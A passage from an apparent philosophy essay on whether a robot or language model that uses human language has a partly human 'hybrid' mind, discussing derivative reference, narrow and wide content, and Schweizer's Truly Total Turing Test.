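A photocopy of a page about Shakespeare refers to Shakespeare, though the copier has no mind. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, call this derivative reference. They argue that a language model's new sentences can be meaningful in the same second-hand way, because the model takes its words from human text and combines them in ways that reliably make sense.

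This explanation does not easily account for invented names. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to describe a real historical figure under a made-up name. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but presumably nobody had used it for him before, so the model can't have copied the reference. They suggest that the simplest explanation is that the model intended the name to stand for Robespierre. An interpretationist would take that as evidence that the model really has intentions.

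Stone and Stojnić reply with the example of a friend who plays the same game. She has another revolutionary, Paul Barras, in mind, but she gets the facts wrong and writes the same text as GPT-4. Her text is still about Robespierre, so an intention to refer to him cannot be what makes the name refer to him. This seems right about the name, but it doesn't address Lederman and Mahowald's separate argument that attributing an intention to the model also helps predict how it would answer further questions about Marion Starlight.

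For Schweizer, it is crucial whether a model only passes on human meanings or has intentions of its own. In the first case there is no mind for those meanings to be part of, while in the second the model may be a hybrid in his sense.

The comparison with Robbie has limits, though. Robbie sees logs and steps over them, and a model that handles only text does neither, although a model that controls a robot is closer to him. Schweizer also stipulates that researchers custom-designed Robbie's architecture and that it works quite unlike a human mind. Engineers choose the general design of a language model, but most of its detailed processing comes from training on human writing. Human language therefore helped shape the model's processing as well as giving its words their public meanings, so a model may derive more from us than Robbie does.

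### The part of a thought that stays inside

Philosophers call the content that depends on a thinker's surroundings "wide" content, and the part that depends only on what is inside her "narrow" content. The women on Earth and Twin Earth both go to the tap when they are thirsty, and it would be strange if their thoughts had nothing in common that explained this. In the 1980s Jerry Fodor proposed treating narrow content as a function that takes a thinker's surroundings and gives a wide content:

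n(Earth) = H₂O

n(Twin Earth) = XYZ

Both women have the same n in their heads, and they think about different liquids only because they live in different places.

In Robbie's case, artificial circuits realise the n. If narrow content is all that psychology needs, nothing in his mind is human, only the language we use to describe it. Schweizer could correctly answer that nobody can say what Robbie believes without using public words, but describing something in human terms does not make it partly human. Scientists weigh moon rocks in kilograms, a unit that people invented, and the rocks have no human component. Burge's argument is a better answer because it concerns the content itself, not only the description. Narrow content therefore does not refute Schweizer's conclusion but limits it to one kind of content, which is arguably not the kind that explains why Robbie lifted his leg.

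Another approach identifies the narrow content of a concept with its role in reasoning. Piantadosi and Hill defend language models this way, pointing out that concepts such as "justice" and "prime number" get much of their meaning from their relations to other concepts, which a model can learn from text. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that a pattern of relations is not enough. An electrical switch that turns on only when both of its inputs are on has the same pattern as the word "and", but it doesn't mean "and". Robbie's concepts have more than a pattern, since they are connected to logs and to his legs. But logs are outside him, so the content these connections provide is no longer purely narrow.

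If a concept's role matters to its content, Robbie's narrow content might also be less alien than his architecture. To talk sensibly about logs, he has to infer that a log is wooden, that it came from a tree and that it probably won't move by itself. At that level of detail, his concept of a log has much the same role as ours, however differently his circuits work.

### Whether a community is a component

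Even if the content of Robbie's beliefs depends on English speakers, Step 6 doesn't follow, because one thing can depend on another without containing it. A genuine ten-pound note differs from a perfect forgery in that the Bank of England issued it, but the Bank is not a component of the note. Similarly, Robbie's belief could be about arthritis because of how doctors use the word, without any doctor being part of his mind. The critics of the extended mind objected to treating causes of a mental state as parts of it. The objection here is slightly different, because the Bank not only causes the note to exist but is also part of what makes it money.

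Robert Wilson's idea of wide realisers would allow Schweizer to say that the community is literally part of what realises Robbie's belief. If the total realiser includes the people who use the word "arthritis", then it includes living tissue. This would be a stronger result than Schweizer wants, since his examples are supposed to contain no living matter. The claim is also doubtful, because if every doctor died tonight, Robbie would still have the same belief about arthritis tomorrow. The belief depends mostly on how people have used the word in the past, and it would be odd to count past usage as part of a machine's present state.

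*Reference without Deference* defends a "pure externalism" on which people can share content without deferring to experts or to their community, and it denies that Burge thought deference necessary. If pure externalism is correct, Robbie could share our concepts more easily, but the living experts would look even less like parts of his mind.

Schweizer would probably say that the human component is abstract, a set of meanings rather than a group of people. He can still use "hybrid" to distinguish Robbie from us, even though we also inherit a language we did not create and he says that Robbie's wide beliefs are no more artificial than ours. Robbie combines a human language with an artificial cognitive architecture, whereas our language and architecture are both human.

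However, it marks a difference in ancestry, as it did with the first robot, and a human language can come to have mixed ancestry too. *Technohybridism* (2026) examines how the meanings in a community change once people start to pick up language from model output. If chatbots gradually changed how English speakers use some word, a child who learned it would inherit content partly from machines. She would then be a hybrid too, and so would nearly everyone she talked to.

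### Robots with a language of their own

Schweizer says in a footnote that a wholly artificial mind would require a "Planet of the Robots", where a community of feral machines that nobody has programmed with a human language develops a language of its own from scratch, as our ancestors did. The content of their thoughts would then be artificial, just as the content of an extraterrestrial's thoughts would be alien.

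In the 2012 paper, Schweizer builds his Truly Total Turing Test around this idea. A community of machines of a certain type would pass if it could produce a language and a culture from the same starting point as human beings before language. He imagines a neural network that learns English well enough to pass every test of individual ability. Its success would depend on humans having invented English, because networks of its type could never have invented a language like it. Our ancestors took tens of thousands of years to develop language and culture, so he suggests simulating a community of machines much faster than real time.

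This is a sensible way to find out what a type of machine can do. It also gives "hybrid" a more useful meaning than ancestry does, since it concerns whether Robbie's kind could manage without us. But it is less relevant to whether Robbie himself has beliefs, because a person who could learn languages but could never have helped create one would still believe there was a log in front of her.

The footnote also causes a problem for Schweizer's reason for calling English biological. He says natural languages count as organic because they evolved over many cycles of adaptation and selection. The robots' language would have evolved that way too, so by the same reasoning it would be organic, and the robots would be hybrids after all.

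Schweizer could instead distinguish between what people designed, such as Robbie's architecture, and what nobody designed, such as English. But then a Robbie who spoke only Esperanto, which L. L. Zamenhof designed, would have an almost purely artificial mind. Schweizer can't want that result, because the meanings of Robbie's words would still depend just as much on a human community.
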